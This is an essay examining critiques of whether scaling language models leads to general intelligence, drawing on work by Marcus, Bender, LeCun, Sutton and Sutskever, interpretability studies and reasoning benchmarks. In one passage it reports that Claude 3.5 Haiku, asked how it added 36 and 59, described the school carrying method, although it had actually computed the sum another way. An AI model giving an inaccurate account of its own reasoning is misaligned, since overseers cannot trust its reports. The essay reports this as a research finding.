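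Large past losses are better documented. Microsoft's unaudited report for July to September 2025 showed that its share of OpenAI's results reduced its net income by $3.1 billion. Given Microsoft's stake of about 27%, this implies that OpenAI lost about $11.5 billion in those three months. Marcus says that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has ever been demonstrably profitable, apart from one quarter at Anthropic that he attributes to heavy subsidies.

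Marcus also cites falling share prices. When he wrote, Nvidia had fallen 29% in six months, Oracle 35% and the data-centre company CoreWeave 54%. These prices are easy to check, but he himself links the falls to a change of leadership at Nvidia and to the midterm elections, so they don't reflect views of language models alone. He also suggested that Anthropic's stock-market listing could be in jeopardy. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical blog Tech Trenches, the shares began trading six days later. Marcus admits that he misjudged the timing and that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected.

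Anthropic's public listing should improve the evidence, because American public companies must publish audited annual accounts. Tech Trenches dates the company's prospectus to 26 October 2026 and quotes its warning to investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The company also postponed the start of its next pre-training run from November to January for security and alignment reasons. A flat stretch in its loss curve next year could therefore reflect a decision to wait, and would not prove that scaling had stopped working.

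Marcus could be right about the finances of scaling even if he is wrong about the technology, since investors can lose heavily on something that works. But technical progress also depends on the finances. Because the exponents in the scaling laws are small, steady progress from scale requires spending that grows by multiples, and only investors or customers can supply that money. If they lose patience, pre-training runs will stop growing long before anyone finds out at what scale the gains end.

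## The argument that language models lack rules and meaning

Gary Marcus and Emily Bender both think a model could become very good at predicting text and still lack something essential, but they disagree about what. Marcus says neural networks don't learn rules that apply to everything, so they fail on cases unlike their training examples. Bender says a model trained only on text never learns what the text is about. People often merge the two arguments, but either could be right without the other. For example, a spreadsheet has the ability Marcus asks for, since it applies its formulas to any number a user types, but it doesn't understand the word "invoice".

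### Rules that apply to anything

Marcus's argument is older than language models. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked the neural networks of their day in "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture". They noted that anybody who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", and argued that this is because the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts by the same rules. A researcher could train a network to handle one sentence and not the other, so nothing about networks explained why the two abilities go together in people. They said a network that did guarantee both abilities would just be another way of running a symbolic system. This makes their position hard to refute, because even a successful network would count in its favor.

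Marcus turned the complaint into a testable claim. He explains it with school algebra in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). Algebra has variables (such as $x$ and $y$), operations (such as addition), and bindings, which give a variable a temporary value. If $x = y + 2$ and we bind $y$ to 12, then $x$ is 14. The same operation works on any number, including one that nobody has ever written down.

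In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus argued that human thought depends on operations over variables and that the most popular neural networks in psychology had none. Part of his evidence came from an experiment in which he and his colleagues played seven-month-old babies two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga". The babies then paid more attention to "wo fe fe", which broke the pattern, than to "wo fe wo", which kept it. They had heard none of these test syllables in training, so remembering particular sounds could not have helped them.

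### The network that turned 15 into 14

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, describes an experiment he first ran in 1997. He trained small networks to copy their input, which is the identity function, $f(x) = x$. The inputs were binary numbers, with one input node and one output node per digit. He trained the networks only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. They learned to copy those numbers and some even numbers they hadn't seen, but failed on every odd number. Given 15 (1111), a network produced 14 (1110). Adding more nodes or layers didn't help.

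The training procedure explains the failure. After each example, it changes the weight of the connection from input node $i$ to hidden unit $j$ by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\, \delta_j\, x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the digit at the input node, $\delta_j$ measures how the error depends on unit $j$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The last input digit is always 0, so this change is always zero, and the connections from that node keep their random starting values. The correct last digit of the output is always 0 too, so training pushes the last output node toward 0 whatever the input is. Two rules fit the examples perfectly: "copy the number", and "copy every digit except the last, then write 0". A person would choose the first, and the network ended up with the second.

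Strictly speaking, the examples favour neither rule. A person's preference for "copy" is a useful bias, and a machine could get a similar one from its design. If the same weights process every digit, whatever the network learns about the other digits carries over to the last. Marcus accepts that convolution, a design common in image recognition, does this for position, so a network that learns to recognise a circle in one part of a picture can recognise it in another. Today's language models use the transformer, a design that applies the same weights at every position in a text.

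That doesn't help with a token that hardly appears in the training text. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own token but was probably very rare in the training text. The model returned "distribute". This commercial product had failed in much the same way as Marcus's tiny networks.

More data also reduces the problem. Marcus conceded in 2018 that with infinite data and computing power, other techniques might hardly be needed. A modern model's training text is finite, but it covers so much that far fewer questions fall outside it. In the same paper, he wrote that deep learning had little to offer on questions such as whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, or whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Chatbots now answer such questions routinely. He underestimated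 how much models could learn from training examples, but he could still be right about problems unlike those examples. Researchers test this by altering familiar problems.

### A network that learned to recombine words

One of the results Marcus cited in 2018 came from Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who had trained networks on commands such as "walk twice" and "look twice", and on "jump" by itself. The networks then nearly always failed on "jump twice".

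Six years later, the same two researchers published the best reply to Marcus, "Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network" (2023). They used an ordinary transformer but changed how they trained it. Every exercise had its own made-up language. In one, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so "dax fep" meant three red circles. In the next, the same words meant something else. The network saw a few examples and had to work out a new combination. Memorising what "dax" meant didn't help, so training rewarded the network for treating each word as a placeholder whose meaning came from the examples. People who tried similar puzzles gave the systematic answer about 81% of the time, and the network did about as well and made similar mistakes.

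A network can therefore learn something that works like variable binding without engineers building symbols into it. Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that it had merely learned to implement a symbolic system, but Marcus's practical conclusion that somebody must add the symbols by hand would no longer follow.

On standard tests, the network still failed whenever an answer had to be longer, or a sentence had a more complex structure, than any it had practised. Lake and Baroni had also designed the exercises to teach this particular skill, so the experiment doesn't show whether pre-training on ordinary text teaches it too.

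### What Marcus would build instead

Marcus wants neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he calls for a hybrid design with a large store of knowledge, explicit reasoning, and internal models of the situation at hand.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, is one of his examples. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was winning. A conventional search program then tried out sequences of those moves, applying the rules of Go exactly. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) divides the work similarly. A rule-based program derives everything it can from a diagram, and if that doesn't solve the problem, a language model suggests an extra point or line to add. The rule-based program solved 14 of 30 olympiad geometry problems by itself and 25 with the language model's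 suggestions.

In Nautilus, Marcus gives several reasons for expecting hybrids to do better. Much human knowledge already exists in symbolic form, so relearning it all from examples is wasteful. Conventional programs do arithmetic and search databases more reliably than networks do. Engineers can verify a symbolic program formally, but they struggle to find out why a network gave a particular answer. He also points to a 2021 competition in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1.

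But somebody has to choose the symbols and write the rules. This is feasible for geometry or Go, but nobody knows how to write rules for judging whether a contract is unfair. Richard Sutton's bitter lesson predicts that systems built this way will do well early and then fall behind. DeepMind's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad offer a rough comparison. Its 2024 systems, which relied on formal languages and symbolic deduction, reached silver-medal standard, and its 2025 language model, which wrote proofs in ordinary prose, reached gold. AI also improved generally in the year between, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the symbols.

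Marcus told Communications of the ACM that combining language models with classical AI "might get us part of the way there", but he doesn't claim that such a hybrid would be enough. There is a separate dispute over whether a language model that runs code already counts as one.

### Marcus's record of predictions

The table lists forecasts specific enough to check. The 2018 entries come from Marcus's *Deep Learning*, and the March 2022 entry comes from Nautilus. The others come from his newsletter and social media posts.

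| Date | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2018 | Deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" | Wrong. GPT-2 and GPT-3 followed within three years |
| January 2018 | If driverless cars disappointed, AI could suffer a sharp fall in popularity and funding | Wrong so far. The cars arrived years late, but investment in AI grew |
| March 2022 | Scaling may already be close to diminishing returns | Wrong about abilities, since GPT-4 came a year later, but closer for pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 |
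| May 2022 | In 2029, AI will still fail at most of five tasks, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs | Too early to judge |
| December 2022 | GPT-4 will still make up facts fluently | Right. OpenAI's own report on the model said so |
| December 2022 | Developers won't be able to connect GPT-4's output to other software with predictable results | Mostly wrong. Developers soon built products that did this, though errors remained |
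| March 2024 | This year will bring seven to ten models at GPT-4's level, price wars and no massive advance | Largely right about the models and prices. OpenAI's o1 was arguably a massive advance |

He offered the 2029 forecast to Elon Musk as a bet of $100,000, which Musk did not take up.

Other well-known statements are too vague to score. In the slides for *A very very brief history of AI so far*, from May 2023, Marcus repeats his 2012 remark that deep learning is a better ladder, but one that doesn't necessarily get you to the moon. He gave no date by which deep learning would reach its limits. The slides also describe two futures year by year to 2029, one with a global AI agency from 2023 and the other ending in civil wars, but he presents these only as possibilities.

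He now says that the 2022 essay "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI". That claim is still unsettled, but the essay also made the forecast about diminishing returns listed in the table.

Marcus has predicted which faults would persist more accurately than when progress would stop. His record therefore supports the reliability claim more than the dead-end claim. Some of his opponents' predictions have been no better. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus noted in 2022 that deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist.

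### The octopus on the cable

Bender's argument doesn't depend on how well a model generalises. She and Alexander Koller set it out in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. By form they mean the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ is what somebody intends to communicate by it. Understanding is getting from $e$ to $i$. Intentions usually concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. Training text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning".

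They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at spotting patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

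The octopus handles small talk well because it has seen plenty of it. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions and asks how B's turned out. The octopus can't build one, since it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it can still pass as B by praising the idea. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and urgently asks how to use them for defence. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here because it has nothing useful to say.

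The octopus story has been a poor predictor of what a text-trained system can say. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear message, it produced nonsense, but current chatbots give sensible advice. The octopus had overheard only two people, while a language model trains on text from millions, many of whom have written about bears. Bender can answer that the advice comes from people who knew about bears, and that the reader supplies the meaning. But no conversation could count as evidence against that answer. The argument then rests on a definition of understanding and can no longer be used to predict which tasks a model will fail.

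The argument also applies only to systems trained only on form. Companies now train many models on images as well, and reward them when their code passes its tests. Even text can contain clues to meaning. William Merrill and colleagues (2021) studied formal languages in which some statements assert that two expressions are equal, as a programmer's tests do. They proved that a learner can work out enough about meaning from these assertions if every expression has the same value wherever it appears. With variable binding, the feature that Marcus cares about, an expression's value depends on context, and getting from form to meaning can become impossible for any computer.

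### What the "stochastic parrots" paper claimed

Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave the argument its famous name in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021). They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms tend to combine, without reference to meaning. They argued that its text seems coherent because people automatically look for a speaker's intention behind any words they read.

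This is only part of the paper. Its other claims would stand even if models understood everything:

- **Cost.** Training ever larger models uses a lot of energy and money. The benefits go mostly to people who are already well off, while climate change hurts others first.
- **Bias.** A huge collection of web text doesn't represent everybody. The paper cited surveys in which 67% of American Reddit users were men and at most 15% of Wikipedia's editors were women or girls. Filters that remove pages containing sexual words can also delete discussions among gay and transgender people.
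- **Documentation.** Developers were collecting more text than they could describe, so nobody could check what was in it or trace a harm back to its source.

The claim about documentation has held up particularly well, since few developers publish their training data. It doesn't depend on the claim about understanding, and evidence that training data is biased doesn't show that a model understands nothing. But the word "parrot" makes it easy to accept or reject the whole paper at once.

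### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can't tell from conversation whether a model merely stitches words together, but its internal activity provides some evidence. In "Emergent World Representations" (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million lists of legal moves from the board game Othello. The model received no rules and no picture of a board, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only about once in 10,000 predictions.

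The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to identify what was on each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% on an untrained model. A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so they also altered the activity until the probe's output showed that a disc had changed colour. The model's predictions switched to moves that were legal on the altered board, even for positions that no real game could reach.

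So training on form alone can produce a usable record of the situation behind the form. Othello is an unusually favourable case because the moves completely determine the board, while sentences about Paris omit most details of the city. A later analysis, "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics" (2024), found evidence that the model computes its board with many narrow rules of thumb, which is closer to what Marcus would expect.

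Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar mixture in 2025, when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two results gave 95. This is more general than memorising the sum, but it isn't the method taught in school. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

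The closest test of Marcus's claim in a large commercial model comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also from Anthropic. A transformer processes each token through a series of layers and holds a long list of numbers for it at every stage. The team calculated how a small change in that list affects what the model goes on to say:

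$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. Averaging over positions in a thousand prompts gave, for each word in the vocabulary, a direction in the model's activity that makes the model more likely to output that word at some point.

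They could then swap one concept for another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction was active in the middle layers. When the team swapped it for the direction for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time.

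Another experiment tests Marcus's claim more directly, because variables in his sense should work with any operation. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" inside the model and then asked for the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap changed all three answers correctly, as if the model had bound a variable to a new value. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It was most reliable for countries and poor for number words. The researchers can't tell whether the model handles small numbers differently or their method fails to find them.

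The results also bear on Bender's argument. The team gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Bender is right that fluent text is poor evidence of anything deeper, since the model can produce it without using this representation. The other answers, however, show that the model does more than continue text fluently.

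Whether this amounts to meaning depends on one's philosophical view of meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in "Meaning without reference in large language models" (2022) that much of a concept's meaning lies in how it relates to other concepts. On that view, an internal representation of France that leads to the right capital, language and continent has much of the concept's meaning. Bender and Koller would say it still lacks any connection to the country or to anybody's intentions.

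Anthropic was studying its own product, so outside checks matter. The comments it invited appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One contributor, Neel Nanda, leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, a competitor. He reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model anyone can download, and is convinced that models store intermediate results in this way.

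Nanda also considers a simpler explanation, that the model might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" and arrive at Paris in one step. In that case, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the final answer should work about equally well at the same layers. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, which counts against this explanation. But on some of the Qwen prompts he looked at, the two swaps worked about equally well.

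The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache were struck that a few concepts are strongly active while most are inactive. They would expect this pattern from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols, though they say the parallel needs more study. If they are right, training has produced part of what Marcus thought engineers would have to add.

Gurnee and colleagues describe their readout as a bag of concepts. It can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are active, but not how the model combines them. A list containing "John", "loves" and "girl" would be the same whether John loves the girl or the girl loves John, so these experiments can't yet answer the question that Fodor and Pylyshyn raised in 1988.

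## The argument for learning from experience and models of the world

Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and Ilya Sutskever helped create the methods behind today's language models. All three believe in neural networks, and none wants engineers to write in the rules that Marcus thinks are missing. They object to how the models learn. LeCun thinks a system can learn too little about the world from text, Sutton thinks copying people is the wrong kind of learning, and Sutskever thinks the models need far too many examples.

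### Predicting summaries instead of pixels

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) asks how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals, and how they could learn to reason and plan. He separately argues that language models' errors compound over a long answer, but his alternative doesn't depend on that argument.

A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a camera pans across a room, the next frame will probably show more wall, but the exact pattern of the wallpaper is anyone's guess. A program that has to draw every pixel spends much of its effort on such details. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) leaves them out:

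1. A neural network called an encoder turns what the system has seen, $x$, into a list of numbers, $s_x$, that summarises it.
2. Another encoder does the same for what comes next, or for a hidden part of the same video. Call this $y$ and its summary $s_y$.
3. A predictor guesses $s_y$ from $s_x$. It can also use a variable $z$ for whatever $x$ leaves open, such as which way a car will turn.
4. Training reduces the distance between the guess and the real summary, $\lVert s_y - \mathrm{Pred}(s_x, z)\rVert$.

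This objective has a useless solution, in which both encoders always output the same numbers, so every prediction is perfect but the summaries contain no information. Researchers therefore have to prevent this collapse, for example by penalising summaries that vary too little.

To act, the system needs a predictor that takes its own actions into account, and a cost function $C$ that measures how undesirable a state is. Starting from a summary of the present, $s_0$, it looks for the actions that minimise

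$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(s_t, a_t).$$

The system simulates various sequences of actions and picks the one with the best predicted results. It then carries out the first action, observes what happened and plans again. For long tasks, LeCun proposes a hierarchy of such models, in which the higher ones predict further ahead in less detail. For example, somebody flying from New York to Paris decides early on to take a taxi to the airport, but doesn't yet plan how to open the taxi door.

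### What V-JEPA 2 did on robots

LeCun's group at Meta tested a simpler version in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). The team trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and predicting summaries of the hidden parts. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports V-JEPA 2's results on two video tests. The model correctly identified the action in 77.3% of clips in Something-Something v2, which shows people doing things such as pushing an object from left to right. On Epic-Kitchens-100, where the task is to predict a cook's next action, it scored 39.7% for having the right action among its five best guesses.

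The team then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, without labels or rewards, and used it to control arms in two laboratories that were not in the recordings. An operator supplied a picture of the desired result. The program simulated hundreds of movements and chose the one whose predicted summary came closest to the summary of the picture.

The arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10%. The team also tried planning with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video frames. Cosmos needed about four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed the pick-and-place task. This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that summaries are better than pixels for planning.

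It is weaker evidence for his larger claims. For the pick-and-place task, the operator also supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, so a person had already done the hierarchical part of the planning. The robot stage needed little data, but the system as a whole learned less efficiently than a child, because a million hours of video is over sixty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake.

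LeCun set up AMI Labs (short for Advanced Machine Intelligence) in Paris with the entrepreneur Alexandre LeBrun. It soon raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). In its public statement, reposted in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), the company repeats the case for JEPA, arguing that much real-world sensor data is unpredictable and that generative approaches handle it badly. French Tech Journal's profile of AMI lists LeWorldModel, a JEPA that learns directly from pixels. According to *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, an encyclopedia entry, nobody expects a saleable product for around five years. Investors are therefore paying for a research programme, and its funding is little evidence of whether it will work.

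### Why Sutton calls language models a wrong turn

Sutton suspects that large language models will become another example of the mistake described in "The Bitter Lesson", though many people take the essay as an argument for them. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that the models use massive computation, but said they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". The supply of that knowledge is limited, and he expects that systems that collect their own data by acting will overtake language models.

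Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and holds that an agent learns from a continuous stream of sensations, actions and rewards. He denies that a language model has a model of the world, because it learns what a person said in a given situation and not what the world does in response. He doesn't count next-token prediction as a goal, because it changes nothing outside the model. Without a goal, he argues, no answer is better than another, and the model can't improve from experience once people are using it. If a customer reacts in an unexpected way, the model's parameters stay the same.

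Reinforcement learning provides a standard of success, but the reward can come very late. Sutton's solution, which he helped to invent, is temporal-difference learning. The program learns a value function $V(s)$, an estimate of the total future reward from state $s$, and updates it after every step:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, and $\alpha$ is the step size. In chess, where the only reward is for winning, $V$ is roughly the chance of a win. If a capture raises $V$ from 0.5 to 0.7, the difference of 0.2 reinforces that move before the game ends. Sutton thinks the same process could guide an agent through a ten-year project.

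David Silver and Sutton describe this programme in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025). They expect agents to learn over months or years from rewards based on measurable results, such as a user's heart rate or exam marks, rather than on a person's opinion of an answer. One example they give is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated another hundred million through reinforcement learning. But AlphaProof was built on a pre-trained language model, which makes it an awkward example for anyone who thinks such models are the wrong place to start.

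Patel suggested to Sutton that imitation gives a model a reasonable first guess, which lets it succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to take over. Sutton replied that this could work in principle, but that starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad" because researchers become attached to it. His best example is AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself and surpassed AlphaGo, which had started from human games.

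Go is a favourable case, however, because a program can play millions of games against itself under exact rules. No comparable simulator exists for a law firm, and a system that started there with random actions might never earn a reward to learn from.

Sutton also weakened his claim about goals. When Patel mentioned the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He said mathematics is different because its consequences can be computed, while the empirical world has to be learned. Software is somewhere in between, since tests can check a program but its users may still hate it. The objection is therefore strongest for work whose results appear slowly and outside the computer.

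Sutton's point about learning on the job is harder to dismiss. He argues that the world is too big for anybody to teach a system everything in advance, including the habits of a particular client. Developers partly get around this by letting a model keep notes and reread them later, but Sutton wants the lessons to change the network itself. Nothing about language models rules that out. In 2025 the software company Cursor described repeatedly retraining its code-suggestion model based on which suggestions users accepted. That model had a narrow job and a very clear reward. It is much harder to do the same for a general assistant without damaging what it already knows.

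### How much a child hears and a model reads

Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who ran the 2023 BabyLM Challenge, a contest for models trained on small amounts of text, estimated that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. At that rate, a child would hear at most 84 million words by the age of 12. The 33 trillion tokens used to train the larger DeepSeek-V4 model would be about 25 trillion words of English, roughly 300,000 times as many.

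Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, considers this gap fundamental. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, he said models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first. Companies choose reinforcement learning tasks that look like the tests they want to do well on, which would help explain why a model with excellent scores can fix one bug, introduce another, and then bring back the first.

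LeCun has argued in talks that the comparison of words misses most of what a child takes in. On his figures, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

That is about as much data as the text used to train a large model. But people born blind also learn to speak and reason, so the amount of visual data can't be the main explanation.

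Evolution may have given children a head start. Sutskever finds this plausible for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent. Since people learn these subjects quickly too, he concludes that people have a better general method of learning. He says he has ideas about what that method is but can't discuss them because of competition, so outsiders can't assess them. His company has raised $3 billion to pursue its own research.

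Learning from experience doesn't automatically make AI systems learn as efficiently as people. Transformer compares the 50 supervised hours that a learner driver needs in Florida with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's driverless cars have travelled, plus billions in simulation. Sutton admits that reinforcement learning also lacks a good method for transferring what a system learns to new situations. He blames gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, because it finds a solution to the problems in the training data without favouring one that will also work on new ones.

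A system that learns this slowly isn't very intelligent by Chollet's measure. Inefficiency matters less to someone who only cares what work the system can do, because a system trained on nearly everything written may still do most office jobs well. It will struggle where little has been written, such as in a new company or under a new law, so the importance of sample efficiency depends on how much valuable work is done in such conditions.

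When Sutskever spoke of a return to research, he also doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He noted that none of the original transformer experiments used more than 64 chips. Patel answered that the transformer became standard only after researchers tested it at increasingly large scales, and Sutskever agreed. OpenAI's renewed progress in pre-training in 2026, which apparently combined new research with more computing power, fits both men's views.

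### What language models have already absorbed

Companies have already adopted part of what these critics recommend. Sutskever said, citing posts he had read online, that companies now use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. Many language models can process images or video. Google DeepMind is also building world models, and its Genie 3 (2025) generates a scene that a user can walk around in for a few minutes. Genie 3 predicts the pictures themselves, which LeCun considers the wrong approach, and its scenes have not yet been shown to be good enough for planning real actions.

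Researchers can also combine the approaches. The V-JEPA 2 team connected its video encoder to a language model, which could then answer questions about what happened in a clip. If such a system became generally intelligent, LeCun could say that it needed a world model and OpenAI could say that it was built on a language model, though strictly speaking it would refute the claim that language models are a dead end.

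The alternatives are still far behind language models on general tasks. V-JEPA 2 can't write a contract or debug a program. Transformer notes that planning with world models is limited for now to fairly short, specific tasks, and that language models may reach AGI before any rival is ready. Language models lead partly because companies have spent far more on them. Their success is therefore poor evidence against the alternatives, though proponents still have to show that the alternatives can work.

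### What three quarters of AI researchers doubted

The critics often point out that most of their colleagues agree with them. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025). Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% did corporate research and about 20% were students. Among those who answered the question on AGI, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

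The question did not mention language models, although The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, does. It also did not define current approaches, so some respondents may have been thinking of bigger pre-training runs and others of everything that companies were doing. The society published the results in March 2025, about six months after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, but before the release of GPT-5 and the 2025 olympiad results.

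The 76% who held this view are a share of those who answered the question, not of all 475 respondents, because people could skip topics. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems. If the section on AGI had a response rate in that range, the 76% would be about 110 to 200 people. They chose to answer and may not be typical.

Among respondents who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. A few months later, DeepMind produced olympiad proofs in prose that met the gold-medal standard. This is evidence against their estimate, though olympiad problems involve only one kind of reasoning.

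The 76% figure is still evidence that doubts about scaling were common among researchers in early 2025, well beyond a few famous critics. But it doesn't show that the doubters thought AGI was far away. Someone who expected one more invention as important as the transformer, and AGI soon after it, could have given the same answer.

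## Whether reasoning fails when a familiar problem is changed

If a language model solves problems by applying general rules, it should do just as well when a problem changes but the rules for solving it don't. Marcus's theory predicts that models will often do worse. To test this, researchers take a problem that models usually solve and change its wording, numbers or size while keeping its logic. If accuracy falls, the model was probably relying on something other than general rules, such as similar problems it saw in training.

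Accuracy can also fall because the new version is harder, ambiguous or impossible to solve, or simply by chance. Most disputes about these experiments concern these possibilities. The results also quickly become outdated as companies replace the models tested, which has already happened to those from before 2025.

### Five small kiwis

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 models on altered problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of over 8,000 school arithmetic problems. The team, nearly all at Apple, turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. In another set, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

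In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. Small kiwis are still kiwis, so he has

$$44 + 58 + 2 \times 44 = 190.$$

OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models had seen many training problems in which a remark like this called for subtraction.

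The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two small models and three of the strongest models of the time.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
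| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers made little difference to the strong models' scores, and o1-mini scored slightly higher. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered every model's score, but by very different amounts. Compared with the versions that changed only names and numbers, Phi-3-mini lost 63 points and o1-preview lost 15.

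The effect of new names and numbers may be smaller than it looks even for weak models. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, pointed out that 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent questions. They fitted a model that allows for this:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + u_q$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, $V$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original, and $u_q$ is how easy question $q$ is in general. The effect of changing the question, $\beta_1$, was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 downloadable models they tested. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder, and allowing for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results would not be significant under the assumptions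 of some earlier critics, though they don't share those assumptions.

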